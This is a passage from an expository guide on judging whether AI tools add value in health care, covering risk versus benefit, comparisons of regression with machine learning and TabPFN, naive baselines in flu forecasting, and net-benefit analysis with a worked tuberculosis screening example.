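| The data are available, and people can use them ethically and safely | Yes, for the data that the system needs in use | No: PRISM had its data |

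The fourth condition is the most important, but it is closer to a conclusion than a test. A buyer can judge that it is met without naming anyone who would act. In 2013 a Welsh health board could have done so in good faith, because advisers across Europe were recommending this kind of tool. The condition becomes testable if the buyer has to write down who will do what after a high score, and what evidence shows that this action works.

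Meeting all five conditions is not enough to justify using AI. The buyer's guide mentions simpler solutions only for cases where a condition fails, but the HIV clinic in the previous section could have met all five and still been better off with its paper register.

### The Digital Medicine Society's exercise

DiMe's exercise is for hospital leaders, working alone or with clinical, data and IT staff. They list problems under four headings: strategic and clinical priorities, operational frustrations, areas with much data but little insight, and the organisation's history with new technology. They then pick one or two problems that recur, matter to the organisation's goals and can be measured in some way, and write a problem statement that sets out the problem, whom it affects, its measurable consequence and the expected gain.

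DiMe lists four signs that AI may be the wrong answer. One is that a change in workflow alone could solve the problem. This is a necessary check, and the NHS conditions don't include it. Another is that the problem is too vague to measure, which is a good reason to stop, at least until someone has measured it. The third is a lack of good data for training and adapting a tool. This rules out building one, but someone buying a tool may need only enough local cases to test it. The last is an unclear or marginal financial return. A marginal return is a reason to decline, but an unclear one may justify a small trial, because the return on a new tool is often unclear until someone tries it.

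DiMe suggests that AI is most useful for problems that involve patterns, predictions, personalisation or complex data. These features are neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to be useful. AI can help transcribe a consultation, which involves little prediction in the medical sense, and almost every clinical problem involves patterns of some kind, including problems that a simple tool such as a thermometer can solve.

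The sample statement begins "Our system is struggling with identifying patients at high risk of deterioration" in the emergency department, and promises 20% fewer preventable escalations and $500,000 in annual savings. Because it describes the problem as a missing prediction, a prediction tool will naturally look like the answer. But patients might be deteriorating because nurses have no time to repeat their observations, or because no senior doctor is free to come when a nurse calls. The template has no place to record the cause, who makes the decision, or what that person would do differently.

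### Why risk differs from benefit

Even when staff have an action ready, a model that finds the people in most danger may not find the people whom the action would help most. Let Y be 1 if a person has the bad outcome and 0 if not. Write Y(0) for what would happen without the treatment and Y(1) for what would happen with it. For people with characteristics x, averaging over everyone like them (E),

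risk(x) = E[Y(0) | x]

benefit(x) = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | x].

Suppose a nurse can visit 100 people. In one group, 40% will be admitted to hospital without a visit and 38% with one. In another group, the figures are 20% and 10%. Visiting the first group would prevent two admissions, and visiting the second would prevent ten. But a nurse who chose the people at highest predicted risk of admission would visit the first group, even if the predictions were perfectly accurate.

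Risk is a good guide to who will benefit most if the treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion k, because then benefit(x) = k × risk(x) and both give the same ranking. If k varies from person to person, the rankings can differ.

*Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility*, a modelling study of Chinese adults, compared two rules for prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol. One rule selects people by their risk and the other by their expected benefit. Among those aged 40 to 60, people selected only by the risk rule had an average systolic blood pressure of 165 mmHg and an average LDL ("bad") cholesterol of 2.4 mmol/L. Those selected only by the benefit rule averaged 145 mmHg and 4.0 mmol/L. The risk rule was therefore offering a cholesterol drug to people whose risk came mainly from blood pressure.

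Inoue (2025), in *The High-benefit Approach*, reports a larger gap from a reanalysis of SPRINT, a large trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. Intensive treatment lowered the risk of cardiovascular disease by 1.65 percentage points among people with a systolic pressure of 130 or more, and by 9.36 points among people predicted to benefit by a machine-learning model. These are averages per person treated, and leaving out everyone with no predicted benefit will raise such an average almost by definition. A trial that used each rule to decide which new patients to treat would be a fairer test.

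Estimating benefit is also much harder than estimating risk, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested both kinds of targeting on data from five randomised trials: grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. High-risk people tended to benefit more in most of the trials, though the margins of error were wide. In the job-training trial, risk made no difference. Targeting by estimated benefit was clearly better than targeting by risk only for school classes. When the researchers gave the model the outcomes, to imitate a much better estimate, targeting by benefit did better in all five trials.

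So a health service without a large trial will often have to target by risk, which is usually better than choosing at random. It should still look for evidence that its planned action works for high-risk people. If none exists, the service could offer the action to a random half of the people flagged and compare the two halves.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known warning about confusing the two comes from an American project in the mid-1990s that tested machine learning on patients with pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Doctors wanted to know each patient's chance of dying so that they could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. In one set of patients, when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, they gave the one who died a higher risk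 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

A third, more readable method produced a list of rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the doctors needed to know what would happen to these patients at home, and the records showed only what happened under intensive care. A doctor who followed the model would have withheld the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

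Ordinary accuracy testing would not have caught this. Developers test a model on patients left out of its training, but those patients had been to the same hospitals, where people with asthma also went to intensive care, so the model would have predicted their outcomes correctly. In his 2022 slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says the original model would suit a health insurer, who needs to know what usually happens, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

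The project's researchers knew how to correct the asthma error in the neural networks, but they chose logistic regression instead because they couldn't see what other similar errors the networks contained. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model learned the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which Caruana's team suspected had the same explanation. Readability helped here because doctors could read the model's rules and recognise a wrong one. A team can also catch this fault before building anything, by asking what care the people in its records received and whether the model's users might take that care away.

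### The argument against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The first of their seven objections to it is the gap between prediction and action.

1. Developers promise that these systems are accurate, fair and efficient, and the public accepts them on those terms. Keeping the promises is therefore a minimum condition for a system to be legitimate.
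2. Seven flaws undermine the promises. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. The recorded outcome differs from the one that matters. The training data differ from the place of use. Social outcomes are hard to predict. Performance differs between groups. A proper right of appeal uses up the time that automation saves. People change their behaviour to suit the score.
3. These flaws arise from the ordinary steps of building such a model, so they recur in every application, and developers cannot remove them by technical means without losing what made the approach attractive.
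4. Everyone should therefore presume that a new application is illegitimate until its developer has answered each objection.

To support the third premise, the team reviewed 387 documents, found 47 applications and studied eight in detail, including bail decisions, hiring and a program by the company Optum that selects patients for extra care. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight.

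That doesn't prove the flaws are inherent. The team chose the eight systems partly for how severely they affect people's lives, and "partial" evidence includes the team's own reasoning and findings about similar systems. For Optum, the team had concrete evidence of only two flaws. One was that the program used healthcare costs as a proxy label for medical need, and a developer can replace that label. Still, the conclusion only shifts the burden of proof, which needs less support than a ban would.

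Another objection is that the alternatives are also flawed. Wang and colleagues describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, and they accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, is worse. They suggest using simple published categories, or a lottery among people who qualify. As an example, they cite the early distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, which used age and occupation categories that people could understand, plan around and argue about. Age bands are themselves a crude prediction of risk, so the example supports simple, open predictions more than it supports avoiding prediction.

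The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues raise a third objection. They argue that some decisions need only a prediction, as when someone checks the chance of rain before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Their medical example is hip and knee replacement, which does little for a patient who dies within the year. They calculate that if the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk of dying gave up their operations to lower-risk patients, 10,512 futile operations would be avoided, but 38,533 would be postponed for people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues reply that this means nearly four mistaken postponements for each correct one, and that survivors differ in how much surgery helps them. The second point is strong, but the first leaves out the patients who would receive those operations instead. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much they would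 gain.

In health, the argument covers less than its title suggests. Software that finds TB on an X-ray falls outside the definition because it detects a present illness. Outbreak forecasts for whole districts and language models that draft letters also fall outside it. PRISM, QRISK3 and the HIV clinic's model of missed appointments come much closer to meeting the definition, although they fit it less well when a clinician treats the score as one factor among several. The objection about unpredictability concerns social outcomes more than biological ones, so it applies better to missed appointments than to heart attacks.

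Wang and colleagues also demand more justification when the stakes are high, when people have little choice and when the decision imposes a burden. The last two conditions hardly apply to QRISK3, because a patient can refuse a statin, but they do apply to a score that decides who gets a scarce organ. Wang and colleagues cite a proposal to allocate donor kidneys in the United States by predicted years of life gained. It failed partly because the predictions were too inaccurate and partly because patients whose kidneys failed young would have had an advantage. An assessor can therefore apply the presumption strictly to tools that ration or withhold care, and more lightly to those that offer something extra.

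### Starting from the decision

Several publications from 2026 set out steps for acting on these warnings. Si and colleagues estimate that researchers publish 10,000 new clinical prediction models a year. They want a team to define the problem, the place in the care pathway, the intended user and the action before it looks for data. The team should then write down how a score is supposed to change care and health, look for existing tools, and set points at which it will decide whether to continue. Their example is CanRisk, a cancer-risk calculator that some GPs found took longer to complete than a normal appointment. Developers who had first asked how long appointments last could have designed a shorter form.

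Zhou and Geng advise developers to start by asking which decision is difficult, consequential and currently poorly supported. They also advise checking capacity, because a model that marks 25% of a school's pupils as high risk may be unusable if no one can assess those pupils. Susanto and colleagues recommend treating AI as one of many possible interventions, particularly where staff and equipment are scarce.

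These publications give little guidance on who should choose the problem. Lamberts, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) are more definite in *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians*. They interviewed 20 Dutch hospital physicians about good medical work and AI, then held two focus groups of 15 people each, including physicians, hospital managers and AI developers. They advise starting with a problem that physicians recognise from daily work and letting each specialty decide which problems matter. The team then uses interviews and observation to find out whether the problem is real, widespread and serious enough in different roles and kinds of hospital, before anyone considers whether AI is the best solution.

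Validation is the most useful addition, because one department's complaint can easily become a hospital-wide purchase. Letting specialties lead is more debatable, because the focus-group participants had chosen to attend a session on AI and patients were not invited to contribute. Physicians also see only the people who reach them, so a public-health team worried about families who never come to a clinic would have to ask those families or the community workers who visit them. Nobody has yet shown that projects chosen this way turn out better, and a 2026 review of governance frameworks found none that supplied a tool for assessing need.

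### A one-sentence template

A team can write the whole chain in one sentence:

*In [place], [number] people have [problem] because [cause]; [person] now makes [decision] by [current method], and knowing [information] by [deadline] would let that person [action], which [evidence] suggests would [measurable result].*

For an imagined rural district with low measles vaccination, a good version would be:

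*In our district, 900 of last year's 6,000 infants missed their second measles dose, mostly because their families live over two hours from a clinic; the outreach nurse now sends the vaccination van to villages in a fixed rotation, and knowing each Monday which villages have the most overdue infants would let the nurse send it there first, which last year's visits suggest would reach 300 more of them.*

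A colleague could check every part of this sentence against the vaccination register, the van's logbook or a few conversations with parents. The sentence also leaves the choice of tool open. A clerk could count overdue infants from the register, and a model would be worth considering only if many births were missing from it.

A bad version would be:

*Our district is struggling to identify infants at high risk of missing their measles vaccination, and an AI model trained on our records could predict them with 85% accuracy and improve coverage.*

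This sentence defines the problem as the lack of a model. It leaves out why infants miss the dose and who would use the predictions, and a list of names would not bring the vaccine closer to families who live two hours away. The accuracy target is also meaningless, because 5,100 of the 6,000 infants had their second dose, so predicting that every infant would attend would already be right 85% of the time.

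## Comparison with simpler options

The clerk who counts overdue infants from a register is an example of a comparator, the option against which an assessor judges AI. The comparator can be current practice or the best simpler option. AI's added value is what it achieves beyond the comparator. If V(x) is again benefit minus harm when option x gets the whole budget, then

added value = V(AI) − V(comparator).

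Whether a model seems worth using can depend on what it is compared with. The HIV clinic's model added 16 or 17 useful calls a month compared with random calling, but only four or five compared with the paper register. The clinic's decision depends on the comparison with the register, although a supplier will naturally quote the larger figure.

Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning and AI research for Patient Benefit*, warn of "weak comparator" bias, in which developers make a new model look good by comparing it with a poor alternative or with nothing. They cite a review of 28 studies that predicted deaths using MIMIC, an American intensive-care database. The reviewers rebuilt each study's dataset and ran an ordinary regression on it, which did better than the published model in 64% of cases. The comparison is imperfect because many papers described their patients so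 vaguely that more than half of the rebuilt datasets were over 25% larger or smaller than the originals. The original researchers could have made an exact comparison with little extra work.

### From a changed process to a language model

The options for most health problems run from changing how people work to using a language model. Take a hospital ward where patients deteriorate without anyone noticing:

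| Option | Example on the ward | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed process or more staff | Nurses check vital signs every four hours instead of every eight | Acts on the cause directly | Wages, or time taken from other work |
| Fixed rule | Call a doctor if the heart rate is over 130 | Anyone can learn and check it | Misses patients with several mild abnormalities |
| Points score | Add up points for each abnormal vital sign | Combines several signs, even on paper | Someone has to add up the points, and the weights are crude |
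| Regression | A formula gives the probability of intensive care within a day | Weights fitted to past patients, and a probability | Labelled past cases and a statistician |
| Machine-learning model | A program finds risky combinations of signs and blood tests | Patterns that nobody specified | Usually more data, and more effort to check |
| Language model | A program reads the nurses' notes | Information that nobody entered in a table | Errors that are hard to foresee, and sensitive text to protect |

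A points score such as the NHS's National Early Warning Score can flag patients whom the fixed rule misses. For example, a patient with a heart rate of 115, 23 breaths a minute and a temperature of 38.5°C would not trigger the rule, but would score two points for pulse, two for breathing and one for temperature. The total of five is enough to require an urgent review.

Logistic regression replaces these round numbers with weights estimated from past patients. If p is the probability of the outcome and x₁, x₂ and so on are the patient's measurements, then

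ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

In a regression, each measurement has its own weight, b, which stays the same regardless of the others. If a fast pulse is more dangerous in patients on a certain drug, the statistician has to add a term for that combination, whereas a machine-learning model can find it without help. However, a regression is easier to use at the bedside. *Comparing the predictive discrimination of machine learning models for ordinal outcomes*, a study of dehydration in patients with diarrhoea, points out that a regression formula converts easily into a simple score or a phone app.

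The table lists the options from easiest to hardest to understand and check, not by cost. A ward could try a language model the same day, while an extra nurse costs a salary every year, so an assessor should estimate the cost of each option separately. The options can also be combined, since more frequent checks would make every score and model in the table more useful.

### When flexible models should win

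Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* that no method is best everywhere and that the choice should depend on the data. Machine learning has a clear advantage with images and text. A regression needs columns such as age or blood pressure. A single pixel of an X-ray means nothing alone, so someone would first have to measure every shadow by hand. Sound recordings and free-text notes would also have to be turned into columns before a regression could use them. *Foundation AI model predicts postoperative risks from clinical notes*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes research that uses language models to predict complications of surgery from notes written beforehand.

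Flexible models should also do well when many variables interact and there are enough patients to learn from. Eight variables form 28 possible pairs, and 100 variables form 4,950. A program can consider all 4,950 pairs, which would be impractical for a committee of doctors.

Most clinical tables are less promising. Hu and colleagues describe them as small or medium-sized and noisy, with few variables and mostly simple relationships. Much of what decides whether a patient returns to hospital, such as a family's ability to help at home, is missing from the record. A flexible model may then learn chance patterns in the sample that don't recur in new patients (overfitting). It also has to use data to learn what doctors could have told a statistician, such as that risk rises steadily with age. One study that Hu and colleagues cite found that a random forest, a common machine-learning method, might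 need over 20 times as many events per variable as regression.

### Regression against machine learning

The best-known test of these expectations is now mostly of historical interest. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered 71 studies, published between January 2016 and August 2017, that had tried both logistic regression and machine learning on the same clinical prediction. The studies had a median of 1,250 patients and 19 variables. The review excluded predictions from images and signals, so it doesn't apply to X-ray software.

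Most of the studies reported the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient with the outcome than to one without it. The pneumonia networks' 86% was an AUC of 0.86. The reviewers extracted 282 AUC comparisons and checked each for five possible sources of bias. Four involved treating the two methods unequally, such as by giving them different variables. The fifth and most common was a faulty or unclear test of the finished model, such as testing it on the same patients used to adjust it.

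The reviewers measured differences in ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), a scale that has no upper limit. In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, machine learning outperformed regression by 0.34, enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to 0.81. In the 145 at low risk of bias, the average difference was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If regression had an AUC of 0.75, that interval would correspond to an AUC between 0.71 and 0.78 for machine learning.

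Bias may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups contained different comparisons on different patients. The methods are also now dated. Decision trees were the most common and did worst, and 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used only one hidden layer. Only 23 comparisons involved more than 100 variables, where machine learning should have been most likely to help. Machine learning's median difference in those comparisons was −0.005, but all 23 were at high risk of bias.

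For a clinic, a more important gap is that 56 of the 71 studies did not address calibration, meaning whether about 20% of the people given a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still estimate everyone's risk at twice its true level, which would mislead a doctor who treats patients above a fixed risk. Only one study examined whether using the model would lead to better decisions.

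Later reviews of single conditions mostly agree with Christodoulou and colleagues. In *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction*, the pooled AUC was 0.75 for regression and 0.76 for machine learning. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a 2025 review of stroke models, gives averages of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning. The regression models ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 and the machine-learning models from 0.65 to 0.98, so a hospital choosing a machine-learning model from the literature would take a bigger risk.

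*Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues) covered 90 studies published up to January 2026. The best machine-learning models predicted stillbirth better than the best regressions (p = 0.03), but had no statistically significant advantage for premature birth or small babies. One significant result among three outcomes is weak evidence for machine learning, particularly as almost all the studies were at high risk of bias.

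### TabPFN and small tables

These reviews mostly cover models trained from scratch for each problem. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on about 100 million artificial tables. Each table had its own invented causes and effects, and the network, which is of the same general type as those behind language models, learned to fill in answers that were hidden from it. A hospital can give it a table of past patients with known outcomes, along with the new patients, and get predictions without training a model itself.

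TabPFN has learned how columns in a table tend to relate before it is given any local patient data. This weakens the usual argument for regression in small samples, which is that a flexible model would have only the local patients to learn from.

Hollmann and colleagues designed this version for tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On 29 general classification datasets, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest rivals tuned for four hours. The researchers rescaled the AUCs on each dataset so that the worst method scored 0 and the best scored 1. On this scale, it averaged 0.939 with default settings, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the best single rival, which adds together many small decision trees. If the methods' AUCs on a dataset ranged from 0.80 to 0.82, a lead of 0.187 on this scale would be an AUC difference of less than 0.004.

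Results on medical data are more modest. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with 12 older methods on 12 tasks, mostly in cancer. TabPFN beat the best older method on two tasks and lost on ten, usually by no more than 0.02 in AUC. This comparison favours the older methods because it picks the best of the 12 after seeing the results, and some datasets were far too large for TabPFN to use fully. However, the best older method was always based on decision trees, never logistic regression, so the study doesn't support staying with regression.

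Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, used eight small datasets from one Chinese hospital. Four of them show how much the gap between regression and TabPFN varied:

| Prediction | Patients | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke of unknown cause, from heart ultrasound | 310 | 0.785 | 0.784 |
| Adenomyosis, a disease of the womb, from laboratory tests | 1,192 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
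| Stroke of unknown cause, from laboratory tests | 289 | 0.831 | 0.887 |
| Deep vein thrombosis in intensive care | 789 | 0.693 | 0.777 |

The gain for thrombosis is large, but at the cut-off the researchers used, TabPFN found only 8% of the patients with clots and regression found 0.3%. A hospital would have to use a much lower cut-off for either model to be useful, which would cause more false alarms. Wu and colleagues tested every model on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, so the gains may be smaller at other hospitals.

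Large gains over simpler models seem to be the exception. In *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026), the scores of TabPFN and logistic regression differed by no more than 0.02 on eight of nine health tasks, but on a kidney dataset TabPFN scored 0.818 and regression 0.688. TabPFN's lead over tree-based methods can also disappear on intensive-care data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that a newer version, TabPFN-3, scored 0.79 on MIMIC, while the tree-based method XGBoost scored 0.82.

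Few of these comparisons tested calibration closely, which is hard to do with real data because nobody knows a patient's true risk. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, therefore simulated patients whose true risks were known. TabPFN-3.5's risk estimates were about as close to the true risks as those from a cautious form of logistic regression in 44 of the 48 main scenarios. They were closer in the other four, which all had only 200 patients and an outcome that affected 3% of them. "About as close" allows for real differences, since even perfect predictions would have earned that label in 12 of the scenarios.

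Ebrahim also generated 1,000 random designs. TabPFN-3.5 and two similar models were clearly better calibrated than regression in 25% to 38% of these designs and clearly worse in none. Their advantage appeared mostly in small tables with many variables, where the older advice would have favoured regression.

The conclusion Christodoulou and colleagues reached in 2019 therefore holds only in part. On many clinical tables, regression still comes within 0.02 of the best method, so the best method correctly ranks at most two more of every hundred pairs of patients. The kidney and thrombosis results show that it is no longer safe to assume this for a new table. Since TabPFN needs no training, a team that has already prepared its data can run it alongside a regression and a tree-based model and measure the gap. Whether the gap justifies a model that is harder to explain and maintain depends on how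 many decisions the model would change.

### Google Flu Trends and the naive baseline

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is a public health example of the problem with weak comparators. It estimated flu activity from people's searches in about a day, while the official American figures, based on visits to doctors, took a week or two. At first the two matched closely. But David Lazer and colleagues showed in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

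Lazer's team also tested a simpler option, a projection from the official figures of earlier weeks. Its average error was about a third smaller than Google's. Adding Google's estimates to the projection reduced the error further, to about half of Google's. The searches were therefore useful as a supplement to the official figures. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Forecasting hubs now routinely make this kind of comparison. They collect forecasts from many teams before anyone knows the outcome, which rules out the faulty testing that Christodoulou and colleagues often found. FluSight, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compares every entry with a naive baseline whose central forecast is that next week will be the same as this week.

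Suppose weekly flu admissions are 100, 120, 150 and 140. The naive forecasts for the last three weeks are 100, 120 and 150, which are wrong by 20, 30 and 10, or 20 on average. A model that forecast 110, 140 and 165 would be wrong by 10, 10 and 25, or 15 on average. Its relative error is 15/20 = 0.75, and any figure below 1 means the model beat the baseline. FluSight's measure, the weighted interval score, works on the same principle, but forecasters also score better for giving a narrow range that contains the result.

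The baseline is harder to beat than it looks. Mathis and colleagues (2024) found that only six of 23 models beat it in 2021–22, the teams' first season forecasting confirmed flu admissions. In 2022–23, 12 of 18 did. The hub's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, came second in one season and fifth in the other. The ensemble is therefore a good choice for a health department that can't tell in advance which team will do best.

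A forecast's average accuracy over a season can hide how well it performs when admissions start to climb, which is when managers have to open beds. The naive forecast is nearly right in quiet weeks but always late at that point. In the example above, the model did better while admissions were rising and worse after the peak. Mathis and colleagues found that even the ensemble struggled during rapid change. A department should therefore compare forecasts with the naive forecast separately for the weeks in which it would act on them.

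### A cheaper tool with nobody to run it

Using the simplest tool that works is a good rule. Sometimes that tool needs a person who isn't available, but a computer can often run it instead. If the HIV clinic described earlier lost the receptionist who checks the register, and its records were electronic, a short program could apply the same attendance rule every night without machine learning.

The case is harder when the work requires human eyes. Imagine a clinic that X-rays 1,000 people a month for TB, of whom 20 have it. A trained reader would spot 18 of them at a cost of $1 per film. Software would also spot 18, at $2 per film, so the reader looks like the better choice. But the reader's post was empty for eight of the past 12 months, and nobody looked at the films from those months. A hospital in the capital could read them remotely for $1.50 each. If the software and the remote link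 each fail for one month a year, the annual figures are:

| Option | Months in use | TB cases spotted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local reader | 4 | 72 | $4,000 |
| Software | 11 | 198 | $22,000 |
| Remote reader | 11 | 198 | $16,500 |

The software would spot 126 more cases than the local reader for an extra $18,000, or about $143 per case, which many TB programmes would pay. The rule still holds if "works" means "works with the people who will be there", because a reader who is absent for most of the year does not meet that standard. But the remote reader would spot as many cases as the software for $5,500 less, so the clinic should buy the software only if the capital has no readers to spare or their reports would arrive too late.

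The assessor should also check which worker is missing. Software can replace someone who reads chest X-rays, but not someone who takes them, collects sputum or starts treatment. A person reading X-rays for TB might also notice an enlarged heart or a broken rib, and could teach a nurse to recognise a poor image. If the ministry leaves the post permanently empty because it has bought the software, the clinic loses this other work too, and the assessor should count that loss against the software.

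## Expected benefit: errors, thresholds and the capacity to act

If a team compares human X-ray readers with software only by TB cases found and dollars spent, it leaves out the people without TB whom each option would send for a sputum test. To estimate a tool's benefit, the team has to weigh these false alarms against the cases found, then check how many of the flagged people its staff could test.

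De Hond, Leeuwenberg and colleagues reviewed 72 documents for *Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare* (2022) and found that developers have plenty of guidance on preparing data and testing a model, but much less on measuring its effect on care. Some of the documents advise checking early whether the expected benefit outweighs the cost of building and maintaining the model and the harm from its errors.

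### What accuracy leaves open

Using a poorly calibrated model can be worse than using no model, and the AUC does not detect poor calibration. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) cites a prostate cancer model that underestimated the risk of cancer. Because of this, using the model to decide whom to biopsy would have done less good than biopsying every man with a raised PSA (a blood marker).

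Sensitivity and specificity are more useful to a clinic because it can use them to count both missed cases and false alarms at a chosen cut-off. But they don't determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more case. A clinic has to decide this before choosing between a test that finds more cases and one that raises fewer false alarms.

### Deriving net benefit

Let g be the gain from acting on someone who has the condition, and h the harm from acting on someone who doesn't, both compared with doing nothing. If a programme checks n people and acts on everyone it flags, with TP true positives and FP false positives, the average value per person is

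(g × TP − h × FP) / n.

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces this expression to Peirce, the nineteenth-century American philosopher. Dividing it by g gives the value in units of true positives:

TP/n − (FP/n) × (h/g).

In most of medicine nobody can measure h/g directly. But a doctor can usually say how high a patient's risk would have to be before acting was worthwhile. That risk is the threshold probability, t. At exactly t, the decision-maker is indifferent between acting and not acting, as *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026) defines it. The expected gain then equals the expected harm:

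t × g = (1 − t) × h, so h/g = t/(1 − t).

Substituting this gives the formula that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

Suppose a doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. Then t is 10% and t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. Its benefit equals its harm for people with a 10% risk, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. If it didn't reduce the risk at all, no patient's risk would be high enough to justify it, however accurate the model used to select patients. The Welsh PRISM programme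 may have had this problem, since the case management usually offered to high-risk patients had shown no significant effect.

Developers of machine learning models for heart surgery rarely report net benefit, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of the field. One comparison based on a large national database did report it, and machine learning had only a modest advantage over the established risk score.

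### Screening 5,000 people for tuberculosis

A hypothetical district wants to screen 5,000 people for TB, and 2% of them, or 100, have it. Its X-ray software has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 83%. (The Deployable AI Index, a scoring scheme for AI projects, uses similar figures in its example.) Everyone with a flagged X-ray has a sputum test, which we assume for simplicity is always right.

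The software flags 88 of the 100 people with TB and 17% of the 4,900 without it, or 833. The positive predictive value is 88/921, or 9.6%. Suppose the district would do up to 20 sputum tests to find one case, so that t is 5% and each false positive counts as 1/19 of a true positive. The net gain is then

88 − 833/19 = 44 true positives.

The programme is worth as much as one that found 44 people with TB and tested nobody unnecessarily. That is a net benefit of about 0.009 per person across 5,000 people.

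Giving everyone a sputum test would find all 100 cases, but the net gain would be 100 − 4,900/19 = −158. At this threshold, testing nobody would be better, with a net gain of zero.

The district could also ask people about their symptoms. Suppose the questions pick out 55 of the people with TB and 490 of those without it. The table shows the net gain from each option at three thresholds:

| Who gets a sputum test | TB cases found | Unnecessary tests | Net gain, t = 1% | Net gain, t = 5% | Net gain, t = 10% |
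|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 100 | 4,900 | 51 | −158 | −444 |
| People with symptoms | 55 | 490 | 50 | 29 | 1 |
| People whom the software flags | 88 | 833 | 80 | 44 | −5 |

At a threshold of 5%, the software's net gain over the questions is 15 true positives, about a third of its net gain of 44 over doing nothing. At 10%, the questions do slightly better. A decision curve plots these net gains, per person, across a range of thresholds.

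Acting on a tool's flags is better than doing nothing only if the tool's positive predictive value is above the threshold t. The software's value is 9.6%, so its net gain in the table is positive at a threshold of 5% and negative at 10%.

### Who sets the threshold

Vickers and colleagues leave the choice of the threshold t to the doctor, who decides after talking with the patient. A patient with school-age children may want a biopsy even if the risk is low, while an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures may prefer to wait. Since one tool has to serve both, Vickers and colleagues advise researchers to agree first on a range of reasonable thresholds (up to 20% for a prostate biopsy) and then check whether the tool is the best option across that range. They warn against first finding the thresholds at which a model looks good and then recommending those to patients.

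In the TB example, the software is the best of the four options at any threshold t between about 0.3% and 8.8%. District staff who disagreed about whether t should be 2% or 6% could therefore choose the software without settling the argument, but they would have to settle it if some of them wanted 10%.

In a public screening programme, the people harmed by errors are often not the people who choose the threshold. Someone with a flagged X-ray might gladly give up a morning for a sputum test even if their risk of TB were only 1%. A laboratory manager with a backlog might want to test only people whose risk is at least 10%. Relatives who could catch TB from an undiagnosed person would also want a low threshold, but they are unlikely to have a say in the decision.

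A budget may set the threshold, t, without any discussion. If a sputum test costs $10 and the ministry will pay at most $200 for each case found, it has set t at 10/200, or 5%. The supplier's default cut-off score also implies a threshold, but one that may suit a different country's laboratories. The district can use the local calibration study that WHO advises to find the score that corresponds to its own threshold. It should agree on that threshold with clinicians, laboratory staff and local residents before anyone sees how the software performed.

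### When there are only 300 tests

So far the district has been able to test everyone it flags. Suppose that its laboratory can process only 300 sputum samples for this programme:

| Who gets the 300 tests | TB cases found | Net gain, t = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A random 300 of all 5,000 people | 6 | −9 |
| A random 300 of the 921 people whom the software flags | 29 | 14 |
| A random 300 of the 545 people with symptoms | 30 | 16 |
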